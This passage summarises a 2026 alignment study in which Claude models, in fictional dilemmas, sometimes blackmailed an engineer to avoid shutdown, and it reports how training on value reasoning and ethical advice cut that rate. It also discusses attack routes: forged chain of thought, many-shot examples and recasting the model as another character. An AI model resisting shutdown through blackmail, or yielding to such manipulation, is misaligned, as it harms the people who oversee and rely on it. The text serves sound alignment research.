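Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how well alignment training carries over to new situations. They tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could achieve a goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the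 AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. This matched the best result they got from training on near-copies of the test, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also behaved better in a broader audit. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

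In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, but they might not last through every kind of training. Anthropic says that in a separate project, in which AI agents worked on fixing alignment failures, it did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

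These findings support teaching a model why a conclusion is right instead of training it against particular attacks. A model that has only practiced recovering from one style of bad reasoning may be like Sonnet 4 after it had seen thousands of near-copies of the test. But Kutasov and colleagues didn't insert an argument for blackmail into the model's reasoning, and they switched off the hidden chain of thought in the training examples they compared. A model that decides against blackmail when it reasons from the beginning might still commit it if someone else has written the first 500 words of its reasoning.

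One of their results suggests that such a model would be vulnerable to being cast as a different character. Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself. The good behavior seems to belong partly to the Claude character, which the model doesn't always identify with. Many invented examples of past behavior can suggest that a different character is speaking, and a forged chain of thought might do the same in fewer words.

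Variety in training may help. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary training conversations about harmful requests, added descriptions of tools the model didn't need, and varied the system prompts more. The users' requests stayed the same, but the model improved faster on the dilemmas. A developer could try the same approach with text in the model's own voice by putting the same bad argument in a user's message, a document, an earlier reply and the chain of thought. The developer would also put sound arguments in all four places so that the model doesn't learn to distrust any one of them.
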